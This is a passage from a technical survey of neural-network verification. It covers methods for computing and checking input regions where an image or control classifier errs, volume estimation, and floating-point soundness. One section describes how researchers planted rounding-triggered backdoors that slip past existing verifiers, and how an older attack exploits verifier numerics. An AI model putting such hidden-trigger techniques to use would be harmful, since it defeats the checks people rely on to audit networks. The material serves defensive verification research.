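To choose a coordinate, PREMAP tries halving the part along each one, bounds both halves, and keeps the cut whose polyhedra have the largest total volume. The version Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 compared the estimated volumes directly. Early in a run, the polyhedra are often empty, so every coordinate scores zero. The later version compares smoothed volumes instead, similar to those PREMAP uses to choose slopes. Smoothing reduced the number of polyhedra by 44% and the running time by 51% on average across three control tasks.

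To choose a neuron to cut on, PREMAP counts how many sampled points turn each undecided neuron on and picks the neuron that divides the points most evenly. It then uses the cut to tighten the bounds on the margins. On the side where the neuron's sum z is at most zero, adding βz with β ≥ 0 to a lower bound cannot raise it, so the bound stays valid. The optimiser can adjust β, like the multipliers in INVPROP, and a good choice can offset some of the error from the other neurons.

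A neuron in a deeper layer switches along a bent surface, so the sign of its sum z can't be written as a linear inequality on the inputs. PREMAP bounds z between two linear functions, L(x) and U(x), and Zhang and colleagues state that any linear function between them can serve as the dividing plane. Such a plane keeps the polyhedra from overlapping, but the polyhedra can include harmless inputs.

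For example, suppose the only input x ranges from −1 to 1, a neuron receives z = ReLU(x) − 0.4, and the margin is 0.1 − ReLU(z). Where the neuron is off, the margin is 0.1 and every input is adversarial. A lower slope of ½ gives the lower bound L(x) = 0.5x − 0.4 on z. Dividing at L(x) = 0 puts every x up to 0.8 on the "off" side, but at x = 0.7 the neuron is on and the margin is −0.2, so that input is not adversarial. A safe inner description requires L(x) ≥ 0 on the "on" side and U(x) ≤ 0 on the "off" side, where U is the upper bound on z, and leaves the inputs in between uncovered.

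### Cutting pixels and cutting neurons

Cutting on coordinates works better with few inputs than it does in the running example. Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of cut on three small controllers with four to eight inputs. For balancing a pole on a cart, PREMAP reached 75% coverage with 3 polyhedra when it cut coordinates and 106 when it cut neurons. For steering an aircraft into formation (Dubins rejoin), it needed 2 and 226. For a lunar lander it needed 36 and 134, though the coordinate cuts took longer, 35 seconds against 14. When there are few coordinates, halving one can decide many neurons at once, whereas a neuron cut is certain to decide only one.

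This advantage disappears with images. Over a ball of radius ε, the sum h of a first-layer neuron has a range of width 2ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). Halving the range of pixel j removes only ε|a_j| of that width. With 784 weights of similar size, one cut therefore narrows the range by only about 0.06%. Halving every pixel once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. PREMAP's way of choosing a coordinate also requires too much computation, because it would have to bound 1,568 halves before each cut. Zhang and colleagues report that this can easily exceed the memory of a graphics processor.

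A neuron's switching surface depends on many pixels at once, and splitting the set along this surface removes that neuron's approximation error completely. The number of parts then depends on how many neurons there are whose on/off state is undetermined, which grows with the size of the ball.

In PREMAP's tests on a digit classifier with six layers of 100 units, the number of polyhedra needed rose sharply with the radius. The target class was the correct one, so the polyhedra describe inputs that the network classifies correctly. At radius 0.06, two polyhedra covered the whole set, up to sampling error. At 0.07, covering 75% of the set took 40 polyhedra and 29 seconds, and at 0.09 it took 563 polyhedra and 366 seconds. Without the β terms, coverage at radius 0.09 was 17% after 733 polyhedra.

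Zhang and colleagues also tested patches, small areas in which the pixels may take any value. For a 7-by-7 patch in the corner of the picture, seven polyhedra covered 86% of the correctly classified inputs. Adding one more row of pixels reduced the coverage to 21%, even with 954 polyhedra and more than eleven minutes of computation.

### What PREMAP2 changes

Björklund and colleagues made PREMAP fast enough for convolutional networks, mostly by choosing better neurons to split. Their version, PREMAP2, scores each undecided neuron by its approximation error, because an even division of the sampled points does not indicate how much the bounds will improve. One score is the largest gap between the neuron's upper line and the ReLU. Three others take the maximum error where the neuron is off, the average error there over sampled points, or the area of that error, and multiply it by the neuron's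 weight in the bounds on the margins.

Björklund and colleagues tried random weightings of ten candidate scores in five-minute runs and measured how fast coverage improved. The best combinations used three to five scores. PREMAP's even-division score was associated with slower improvement.

PREMAP2 also uses each cut to tighten the bounds on the inputs. Suppose the running example had another unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1. Where this unit is on, x₁ must be at least 0 because x₂ is at most 1, and x₂ must be at least 0 for the same reason. The box around this part shrinks from the whole square to [0, 1]², and x₁ − x₂ now ranges from −1 to 1 instead of −2 to 2. PREMAP2 does the same for hidden layers, using linear bounds on the neuron it has cut. It then updates the ranges in the later layers.

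PREMAP draws its sample points once, and each cut divides them, so after ten even cuts a part has about a thousandth of them. PREMAP2 draws new points when a part has too few. It first samples from the whole input region and rejects points outside the part. When it rejects too many, it switches to hit-and-run sampling, which starts at a point inside a polytope, picks a random line through that point, and moves to a random place on the segment of the line inside the polytope.

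Finally, PREMAP2 avoids unnecessary work when building an inner description by dropping any part in which no sampled point has the target class. The sample may have missed some points of that class, but this only reduces coverage.

Björklund and colleagues tested how much each change contributes on three colour-image datasets. The new neuron scores helped most, followed by the shortcuts. The backward tightening had only a minor effect because it takes computing time itself, and they suggest that disabling it may be better for larger networks.

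### Results on control tasks and patches

Both tools ran on the same five control tasks, each with ten random seeds and a ten-minute limit, and both cut only neurons. "Parking" is the four-lot network, and VCAS is a family of nine small networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The table gives the average coverage, number of parts and time for inner descriptions.

| Task | Target | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
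|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 90% | 91.5%; 11; 0.9 s | 100%; 4; 0.2 s |
| VCAS | 90% | 90.5%; 31; 3.9 s | 96.4%; 7; 0.8 s |
| Lunar lander | 75% | 48.8%; 4,930; 600 s | 75.0%; 172; 30 s |
| Cart and pole | 75% | 26.6%; 4,662; 600 s | 77.6%; 16; 21 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 75% | 0%; 3,725; 600 s | 46.5%; 1,421; 596 s |

PREMAP2 is clearly better at choosing which neurons to cut, but cutting neurons is not always the right choice. On Dubins rejoin, the original PREMAP reached 75% in 183 seconds by cutting coordinates, with what appears to be the same input region. The machines may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

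Where the cuts go can matter more than how tight the bounds are. Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an updated INVPROP on Dubins rejoin. INVPROP reached 44% coverage with 295 polyhedra in 361 seconds. PREMAP, which cuts coordinates and lacks INVPROP's repeated tightening, reached 77% with 20 polyhedra in 13 seconds.

Björklund and colleagues tested patches on two networks that classify traffic signs in 32-by-32 colour pictures. The patches were 3 to 6 pixels on each side, in random positions, so 27 to 108 numbers could vary. One network had three fully connected layers of 300 units. The other was convolutional, with 28,800 units in its first layer. They compared three tools on how often each covered 90% of the correctly classified inputs within ten minutes. ProbSpec, a tool from 2025, cuts only coordinates. The "hard" cases are those where at least one tool had to cut.

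| Network and cases | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, all | 50% | 85% | 29% |
| Fully connected, hard | 32% | 79% | 4% |
| Convolutional, all | 36% | 70% | 13% |
| Convolutional, hard | 30% | 68% | 5% |

The increase on non-trivial cases is threefold according to the paper's introduction, but closer to 2.4-fold in its table. ProbSpec's results suggest that cutting coordinates already fails with a few dozen free inputs, far fewer than the 3,072 in a full image.

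These figures do not measure how well PREMAP2 would describe adversarial inputs. Björklund and colleagues note that the correctly classified set usually fills nearly the whole patch region. If it fills 98%, the uncovered tenth of it is almost five times as large as the entire adversarial set. Outer descriptions of the correct class could help in principle, because every input outside them is certainly misclassified. But the target for these descriptions was at most 1.1 times the true volume, and in many cases the whole patch region already met it, so the description excluded no inputs and identified no misclassified ones.

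The algorithm can target a wrong class directly, but it then needs sampled points of that class to choose its cuts and estimate coverage. If the adversarial set fills one millionth of the ball, 10,000 random points will probably miss it. The algorithm could instead start from a smaller box around known attacks, such as PARADE's starting box, but it would measure coverage only within that box.

### What the last few per cent cost

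The coverage target greatly affects the length of the description. For VCAS, an exact method needed 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds on average, whereas PREMAP covered 91% of the set with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds. Most of the exact method's polytopes therefore described the remaining 9%.

How many more polytopes a higher target requires depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues found that the number grew roughly in proportion to the target for the cart and pole, where a single margin defines the set. For Dubins rejoin, which has a larger network and six margins, the number rose steeply as the target approached 100%. Raising the target from 75% to 95% may therefore lengthen the list by anything from a little to so much that the tool cannot finish it.

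### Boxes from decision trees

RF-ProVe, from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, gives up the proof for speed. It draws 20,000 random inputs, labels them with the network, and trains many decision trees to predict the labels. A decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so each of its final groups, or leaves, is a box. RF-ProVe takes as candidates the leaves in which every training point has the target class.

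A leaf with few training points may look pure by luck. RF-ProVe therefore draws n new points from the box and keeps the box only if all of them have the target class, where

n = ln δ / ln R.

R is the required share of target inputs and δ is the accepted risk. If the true share p is below R, all n points pass with probability pⁿ, which is less than Rⁿ = δ. For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, n is 688 after rounding up. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs.

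However, an accepted box may contain up to 1% harmless inputs, so no individual input in it is certain to be adversarial. In the running example, the box x₁ ≥ 0.49 contains the harmless point (0.49, 0), and just under 1% of its area is harmless. This box passes the test about once in 940 attempts. A box with only 0.1% harmless inputs passes half the time.

The risk δ also applies to each box separately. With 1,000 candidates that all fall just short of R, the test would accept about one on average. Dividing δ by the number of candidates corrects this, and for 1,000 boxes n only rises from 688 to 1,375. A more awkward flaw is that RF-ProVe accepts a leaf without testing new points if the leaf already contains n training points. The leaf was chosen because those points agreed, so they are not an independent test.

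RF-ProVe also has a coverage theorem, but its conditions are far from those of the experiments. The theorem assumes that the true set consists of boxes and that there are enough training points to populate every small cell of a grid. With four inputs and the experiments' tree depth of 5, that would require more than a billion points, while the experiments used 20,000. In practice, RF-ProVe estimates its coverage by sampling, as PREMAP does.

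The published comparison used R = 0.995, which raises n to 1,379. The table gives the number of pieces, the coverage and the time. The last column gives the measured share of inputs in RF-ProVe's boxes that are harmless or, more generally, don't produce the target output.

| Task | PREMAP | RF-ProVe | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15; 90.8%; 12.8 s | 15; 90.5%; 0.3 s | 0.06% |
| Cart and pole | 66; 75.5%; 32 s | 22; 76.8%; 4.5 s | 0.3% |
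| Lunar lander | 97; 75.1%; 85 s | 42; 75.6%; 59 s | 0.3% |
| Dubins rejoin | 1,002; 78.7%; 656 s | 136; 90.1%; 66 s | 0.3% |

PREMAP missed the 90% target on Dubins rejoin. ε-ProVe, an earlier probabilistic method by Marzari and colleagues that uses a single decision tree, also missed it, covering 85% with 4,929 boxes before running into memory problems. RF-ProVe's advantage comes partly from allowing its boxes to overlap, so the volume they cover is not simply the sum of their individual volumes.

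Testing the boxes with new points was essential. Without this step, the share of wrong inputs rose to 3.5% for the lunar lander and 3.4% for Dubins rejoin, and the number of boxes also rose.

The comparison did not include PREMAP2 or any images. The paper argues that regions of images are less meaningful for safety analysis, but the method would probably fail on images anyway. A tree of depth 5 compares at most five coordinates on the way to a leaf, so a box for a 784-pixel image would leave at least 779 pixels free, and it could be pure only if five pixels almost determined the label.

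Boxes also fit slanted boundaries poorly. In the running example, the strip covers 80% of the set. Adding one box in each of the two missing triangles raises this to 90%, four more boxes raise it to 95%, and another eight raise it to 97.5%. If the pieces can have slanted sides, three cover the whole set.

### Newer uses of partitioning

*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how VERAPAK sorts boxes into safe, unsafe and unknown, and cuts the unknown ones again. VERAPAK cuts each of a box's widest coordinates into d equal slices, so cutting two coordinates with d = 4 gives 16 smaller boxes. It runs attacks to find adversarial points in them, and uses a separate verifier to try to classify each box as safe or unsafe.

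Some boxes along a slanted boundary remain unknown however finely they are cut, so a program could keep cutting them forever. Davis and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that the partitioning procedure terminates and is structurally correct. Structural errors, such as gaps or overlaps between boxes, would invalidate the results without warning. The proof uses exact real numbers, but the Python program uses floating-point numbers, so they tested the program separately.

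VERAPAK calls a box unsafe if it contains at least one adversarial point, so the set of all unsafe boxes could include many harmless inputs. An inner description needs boxes in which every point is adversarial, a stricter result that VERAPAK's rules for verifiers also allow.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* trains a network to mark the states from which a controller can remain safe indefinitely. Gradient attacks search near their starting points for states that the network wrongly marks as safe, and may miss failures elsewhere. The new method uses randomised decision trees, as RF-ProVe does, to find boxes of likely failures, and then draws training examples from these boxes.

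Every example goes through an exact check before training, so including a harmless state in a box wastes only a little time. Missing a region is worse, because its failures would remain in the network until the final verification. The paper reports shorter certification times on all its benchmarks and generally larger certified regions.

Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, avoid the search by designing a predictor whose preimages are easy to write down. Their predictor is the minimum of Q functions, each of which increases with distance from its own centre, and the distance can weight some directions more than others. The inputs with a prediction of at most g are then exactly a union of at most Q ellipsoids. This union describes the predictor's output, whether or not that output is correct. The method works only for a model built this way from the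 start, so it doesn't help with an image classifier that has already been trained.

### One region, a proved union or a probabilistic one

For a large image classifier, a single proved region is usually the realistic choice. PARADE can find one because it starts from attacks instead of random points. One region is also enough when the aim is to produce many inputs that are guaranteed to be adversarial, since that doesn't require covering the rest of the set.

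A proved union of polyhedra is worth computing when someone needs to know where most of the failures are, or needs a tight guaranteed lower bound on the fraction of the ball they fill. This requires a target class that random points hit, and either few input coordinates or few undecided neurons. Splitting on coordinates is a sensible first attempt when there are up to about eight of them, and splitting on neurons is the only practical option for images.

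RF-ProVe needs only the network's labels, so it works even when the weights are secret. It suits problems with few inputs where a small error is acceptable or a quick check follows, as in the training method above. If a single harmless input in the region would invalidate the conclusion, a verifier has to prove each box before anyone relies on it. Boxes that fail the proof can serve as starting regions for branch and refine, since the attacks and samples have already shown that adversarial inputs are common there.

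## Measuring a region and checking that it is right

A proof that every input in a region is adversarial does not give the region's size. The size of a box is easy to compute, but nobody knows a fast exact method for a general polyhedron with hundreds of coordinates. Published sizes therefore often come from two boxes, one inside the polyhedron and one around it.

### Counting pictures in two boxes

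Stored pictures normally use 8-bit values, which means that each pixel has one of the 256 levels 0, 1/255, 2/255, …, 1. A coordinate that runs from l to u can take

⌊255u⌋ − ⌈255l⌉ + 1

of these levels, where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. The range from 0.501 to 0.507 contains two levels, 128/255 and 129/255. The range from 0.503 to 0.505 contains none, so a box with such a coordinate holds no stored picture, even if its volume is positive. Multiplying the numbers of levels over all coordinates gives the number of pictures in the box.

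To find the smallest box around a polyhedron, one minimises and maximises each coordinate over it, which takes 2n linear programs. A box lies inside the half-space w·x ≤ c if its worst corner does:

Σ_j max(w_j, 0)·u_j + Σ_j min(w_j, 0)·l_j ≤ c.

Any box that satisfies this for every row of the description gives a valid lower bound on the region's volume. The largest such box maximises Σ_j log(u_j − l_j). This problem is convex, so it can be solved even with many coordinates.

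The true size can be very far from both figures. Take the corner of the unit cube where

(1 − x₁) + … + (1 − xₙ) ≤ 1.

For n = 2 this is the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. In general its volume is 1/n!. The best inner box has sides of length 1/n, so its volume is 1/nⁿ. The outer box is the whole cube, because each coordinate can drop to 0 if all the others stay at 1.

| Coordinates | Best inner box | True volume | Outer box |
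|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 784 | 7 × 10⁻²²⁷⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹³¹ | 1 |

With ten coordinates, one slanted inequality alone makes the inner box about 2,800 times too small and the outer box 3.6 million times too large.

*Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the PARADE paper, reported the sizes of both boxes. Its method cut the starting box with hyperplanes fitted to sampled points, then shrank the result if the proof still failed. The table gives the median number of pictures in each box.

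| Network | Inner box | Outer box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 10⁵² | 10¹⁴⁷ | 10⁹⁵ |
| Digits, small convolutional | 10²⁵⁸ | 10⁴⁴¹ | 10¹⁸³ |
| Digits, large convolutional | 10⁷⁹ | 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 10²⁶⁵ | 10⁴⁵⁸ | 10¹⁹³ |

Cuts may not shrink the outer box at all. A cut that removes a corner leaves the outer box unchanged as long as every coordinate can still reach its old limits somewhere in the polyhedron. Dimitrov and colleagues made 63 cuts in a test on one picture and a digit network with two layers of 100 units. The outer box still held 10²³² pictures, the same as the starting box, while the inner box held 10¹⁰⁸.

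For PARADE's largest network, the two figures were 10⁵⁷³ and 10⁶⁵⁴, so the polyhedral step may have enlarged the region by any factor from 1 to 10⁸¹. A difference of 6% per coordinate produces a factor of 10⁸¹ over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture. Fitting the largest possible box inside the finished polyhedron might raise the lower figure, since the box that PARADE proved first is not necessarily the largest.

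### Estimating the volume itself

The obvious alternative, computing the polyhedron's exact volume, is #P-hard even for a cube cut by one linear inequality, as noted in *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope* (2016). Linear relaxation produces exactly this kind of region for a classifier with two classes, a ball with one margin inequality. The exact volume may also need exponentially many bits to write as a fraction, according to *A quick estimate for the volume of a polyhedron* (2021).

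The problem is easy when there are few coordinates. *On the reverse Loomis-Whitney inequality* (2016) notes that an exact algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of dimensions. Polaris's mortgage problem has only two free features, so Dimitrov and colleagues could compare exact areas over 20 applications. The median area was 7.9 for Polaris, 7.3 for their own method with DeepPoly, and 16.5 for their method with the tighter triangle relaxation. Two-box figures might not have shown a difference of this size.

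In higher dimensions, random sampling works much better than exact computation, but not in its simplest form. Random points in the ten-dimensional cube land in the corner region only once in 3.6 million tries on average. The usual remedy is to divide the estimate into stages. Raising the limit in the corner's inequality from 1 in 22 steps gives a series of larger regions, each filling about half of the next, that ends with the whole cube. In each stage, one samples the larger region and measures the fraction of points that fall in the smaller one. The product of the 22 fractions estimates the volume. With 10,000 independent points per stage, the typical error is about 5%. The same 220,000 points drawn from the whole cube would probably all miss the corner.

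Sampling each intermediate region requires a random walk, such as the hit-and-run method that PREMAP2 uses. Successive points in a walk resemble one another, so in practice the sampling takes more points. The total work still grows only polynomially with the dimension and the required accuracy.

Software handles fewer dimensions than this theory suggests. *Volesti* (2020), which describes a sampling package for the statistics language R, reports that R's exact volume code generally fails to finish in 20 or more dimensions. The paper's demonstrations include a polytope with 60 dimensions and 180 half-spaces. *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (2014) reports accurate results for "dozens of dimensions". An image region has 784 or 3,072 dimensions, so the two boxes remain the practical choice there. They also give guaranteed limits, whereas a sampled volume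 is correct only with high probability.

### How much of the ball 10⁵⁷³ pictures fill

The ball around the original picture holds far more pictures than the PARADE paper's count of 10⁵⁷³. The following estimate is not in the paper. It assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that the original picture is 8-bit, and that the paper's count uses the same 256 levels.

The radius for this network was 0.008, or 2.04 levels. Each coordinate can therefore move up or down by at most two levels, which allows five values, or fewer for pixels close to black or white. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, so the ball holds up to

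5³⁰⁷² ≈ 10²¹⁴⁷

pictures. The median region of 10⁵⁷³ is about 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁴ of that. Per coordinate it allows 1.5 values on average (the 3,072nd root of 10⁵⁷³), compared with five in the ball. The upper figure for the polyhedron, 10⁶⁵⁴, would raise this average only to 1.6.

Each coordinate that varies takes at least two values. Since 2¹⁹⁰³ is already about 10⁵⁷³, at most about 1,900 coordinates can vary in such a box, so more than a third of all the coordinates are fixed.

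Tiny shares of volume are normal with so many coordinates. A box that kept 90% of the ball's width in every coordinate would fill only about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume. The figure of 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁴ is a guaranteed minimum for the share of the ball that adversarial pictures fill. It doesn't show that they are that rare, and it is too low to be of much use.

### Checks on a finished region

The first check is whether the region lies inside the ball and the valid pixel range. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the ball's own 2n inequalities in the list. If someone has removed them as redundant, maximising and minimising each coordinate over the region will show whether the remaining inequalities imply them. Errors often come from mixing units, because many image networks subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a scale before the first layer, and an inequality for the scaled values is wrong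 for the raw ones.

Next, the region must contain something. A verifier will correctly report that every point of an empty polyhedron is adversarial, as it would for the description −1 ≥ 0 that the slopes (0, 0) gave in the running example. One linear program rules this out:

maximise r subject to w_i·x + r·(|w_i1| + … + |w_in|) ≤ c_i for every row i.

The answer r is the radius of the largest L-infinity ball inside the polyhedron, and x is its centre. For the strip x₁ ≥ ½, the largest radius is ¼, and one possible centre is (¾, 0). The margin there is ½, so the network assigns this point to t. If r is zero, the region is flat. PARADE's boxes are often flat because some pixels are fixed. One can then keep those pixels at their fixed values, which should be valid 8-bit levels, and repeat the test on the remaining coordinates.

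The third check is a new proof for the final inequalities, exactly as stored. A proof for one region also covers every smaller region inside it, but not a larger one. Dropping an inequality or shifting a cut outwards enlarges the region, and rounding the numbers for print can too. For example, writing x₁ ≥ 0.5004 as x₁ ≥ 0.5 adds points that no proof has covered. In the format used by the verification contests, the verifier checks whether any input satisfies all the region's inequalities while another class scores at least as high as t. The region passes if the verifier proves that no such input exists.

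Some verifiers accept only boxes as input regions. We can still use them by giving them the outer box and adding an output c_i − w_i·x to the network for each half-space. The verifier then searches the box for an input where all these outputs are nonnegative and the target loses or ties. The last layer can compute these outputs because pixel values are never negative, so they pass through ReLU units unchanged.

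It is best to check the region with a different verifier from the one that built it, because verifiers make mistakes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on that input. A false proof may therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

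Even after a proof, one should run an attack inside the region to look for points that the network classifies correctly, because this tests the whole verification process, including the file that encodes the question and the class numbering. The attack lowers the target's margin while staying in the polyhedron. The Frank–Wolfe method, which Dimitrov and colleagues used, does this with linear programs. At each step it finds the point of the region where the margin would be lowest if the current gradient held everywhere, then moves part of the way towards it. Because the region is convex, the search never leaves it.

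Random sampling is a poor way to check a region because it can miss counterexamples that a directed search finds. On a digit network with five layers of 100 units, Dimitrov and colleagues drew 100,000 random points from a starting box and found no counterexamples. Their directed search, which samples along a line through the worst point found by an optimiser, found 4,601. In the running example, just under 1% of the faulty box x₁ ≥ 0.49 is harmless, so random sampling needs about a hundred points to find a counterexample. A gradient search needs only one long step. The gradient of the margin at (¾, 0) is (2, 0), and a step against it, stopped at the edge of the box, ends at (0.49, 0), where the margin is −0.02 and the input is therefore harmless.

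The next possible fault is solver tolerance. Linear programming solvers typically accept a constraint that the solution violates by up to about 10⁻⁶, so a reported minimum of zero may really be slightly negative. One can avoid trusting the reported value by using the multipliers that the solver returns with its solution. For any multipliers λ_i ≥ 0, every x in the region satisfies

a·x ≥ a·x + Σ_i λ_i(w_i·x − c_i),

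because each bracket is at most zero. The right side is linear, and the box formula gives its minimum over the ball. Earlier, the minimum of x₁ − x₂ over the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 was −1. The ideal multiplier for that constraint is 1. If the solver returns 0.999 instead, the formula gives −1.001, which is slightly loose but still valid.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

The last check concerns rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) separates rounding in the verifier's own calculations from rounding in the network when it runs. Careful verifiers handle the first problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Their proofs are then correct for the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers, but the network that actually runs is a different function because it rounds.

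Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of the 1 that 64-bit arithmetic gives. A neuron that computes this sum can detect the machine's precision and switch on a hidden behaviour.

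The order of addition also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ gives 512. If 2²⁴ comes first and −2²⁴ still comes last, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Graphics processors and software libraries determine the order, which can depend on how many pictures they process at once.

Szász and colleagues added such detectors to a digit classifier that had been trained to resist attacks. Two of the five altered networks responded to precision, and three to the order of addition. Accuracy was 98.11% with the hidden behaviour off and 0.11% with it on. One network, run in the PyTorch library on one graphics processor, scored 0.11% when given pictures one at a time and 98.11% when given ten at once.

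They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks, using 100 pictures. The verifiers included DeepPoly and β-CROWN, a part of α,β-CROWN. All ten configurations missed the precision backdoor and the hardest order backdoor. All ten detected the easiest order backdoor, and four detected the intermediate one. Szász and colleagues attribute those four detections to luck, because they prove that interval bounds computed in one order may not cover the results computed in another.

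The hardest order backdoor never switched on in any of the eight environments they tried. They still argue that a sound verifier has to cover every possible order of addition, because the possible orders in a real system are very hard to list. That seems right for a network from an untrusted supplier, but too strict for one that its owner trained and runs on known hardware. The case for covering the precision backdoor doesn't depend on this argument, because 32-bit and 64-bit machines are both common.

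They also repeated an older attack by Zombori and colleagues, which targets numerical errors inside the verifier. The attack worked on three verifiers that use optimisation in some form, but on none of those that use only bound propagation. This is another reason not to accept a solver's minimum without recomputing it.

Murray examined how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The certifier bounds how fast each margin can change with the input and calculates in exact fractions. All three image classifiers had certificates that were false for the 32-bit network, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. These radii are Euclidean distances, not L-infinity. At the standard radii, a search among 8-bit pictures around the certified test pictures found no false certificate.

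The result changed when Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron of the digit network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect again at the output. In exact arithmetic these two changes almost cancel, and accuracy only fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large intermediate values increased the rounding errors about a millionfold. The certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures, and the search refuted 24 of them. On similarly altered CIFAR-10 and clothing classifiers, it refuted 7.9% and 2.5% of the certificates. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher.

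Requiring a slightly larger margin protects an adversarial region against ordinary rounding errors. If every computed score stays within δ of its exact value throughout the region, rounding cannot change the sign of an exact margin above 2δ. In the running example, the lower bound 2x₁ − 1 exceeds 2δ where x₁ > ½ + δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶, this stricter condition removes two millionths of the strip's area. The original strip includes points with a margin of exactly zero, where any rounding error can change the label.

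Finding a valid δ takes more work, because it must hold at every point of the region, not just the tested ones. Murray derives such a bound layer by layer and applies it in milliseconds per input. Less careful accounting for rounding can make the proof fail. In the same tests, GPUPoly, an existing verifier that allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks when it ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

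One could also verify the program itself, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) finds that general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks. It also shows that the activation function SoftSign, which never decreases in exact arithmetic, sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic, so a bound that assumes it never decreases could be wrong. ReLU is safer because it introduces no rounding of its own. Finite precision also makes verification harder in theory. Wurm cites a proof that, for certain specifications, verification with floating-point numbers is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE is believed to contain harder problems than NP does.

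A region's description should name the weights file, the number format and the software for which the proof holds. If the owner later converts the network to fewer bits, the proof no longer applies.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

A region is useful only to the extent that a verifier can check it. PARADE's largest network had 62,464 neurons, which was near the limit for verifiers at the time. The 2025 contest included CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, which sort small colour pictures into 100 and 200 classes, and a benchmark based on VGG-16, a 16-layer network for full-size photographs. Kaulen and colleagues report that each tool ran on rented hardware with at most one graphics processor, and that each benchmark had a six-hour limit. Tools may still prove little about a network included in the contest, since what they can prove also depends on the radius of the ball.

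Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that memory is now a main constraint. They ran α,β-CROWN's software on two graphics processors with 48 gigabytes each and proved a property of a large CIFAR-100 network without any splitting. The network has roughly 24 million weights, which take up about 95 megabytes. They also computed bounds for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units and about a billion weights, which took 27 gigabytes on one processor or 13.5 on each of two.

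Data other than the weights often takes up most of the memory. For a digit network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the adjustable slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier handled 4,096 subproblems at once. Dividing the calculation between processors can weaken the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two methods on a six-layer digit network. One changed the bounds by up to 792, which would make them useless for verifying a region. The other left every bound unchanged but saved less memory.

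This work is still at an early stage for transformers, the architecture behind language models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran the verifier for ten rounds of splitting on a vision transformer with about 75,000 weights, to test that the software worked.

Certifiers like the one that Murray tested work on much larger networks, and recent work has applied them to models with billions of weights. They can also prove that a region is adversarial. If the score for t exceeds every other class's score by more than L·r at an adversarial example, and none of these margins can change by more than L per unit of Euclidean distance, then the network predicts t everywhere within distance r. The largest L-infinity ball inside that Euclidean ball has radius r/√n, which is about r/55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. This box is proved correct and takes little compute to find, but it has the same width in every coordinate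 and is likely to be far smaller than one fitted to the network's linear bounds.

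## What a region adds to a list of adversarial examples

A proved region shows that the network is wrong at every point in a set, including points nobody has tested, whereas a list of a thousand adversarial examples shows only that it is wrong at those thousand points. This matters most to someone who cannot control the input exactly. For example, an attacker who prints an altered picture and holds it up to a camera gets slightly different pixel values back. Dimitrov and colleagues started looking for regions because a single adversarial example may no longer fool the network after such changes.

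Adding more points to the list does not close the gap when there are many pixels. Dimitrov and colleagues analysed a simple case in d dimensions, where the adversarial set is a box with sides of length s inside a cube with sides of length 1. Someone labels random points from the cube and uses them to place a straight cut along one side of the box. Even if the direction of the cut is known exactly, keeping at least a share v of the box takes, in the worst case, an expected

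1/(sᵈ(1 − v))

points. For s = 0.9 and v = 0.9, this is 14 points in three dimensions and about 7 × 10³⁶ in 784. Attacks find adversarial points much faster than random sampling does, but they do not spread them evenly over the set, so their list is a poor guide to its edges.

### Regions that only samples support

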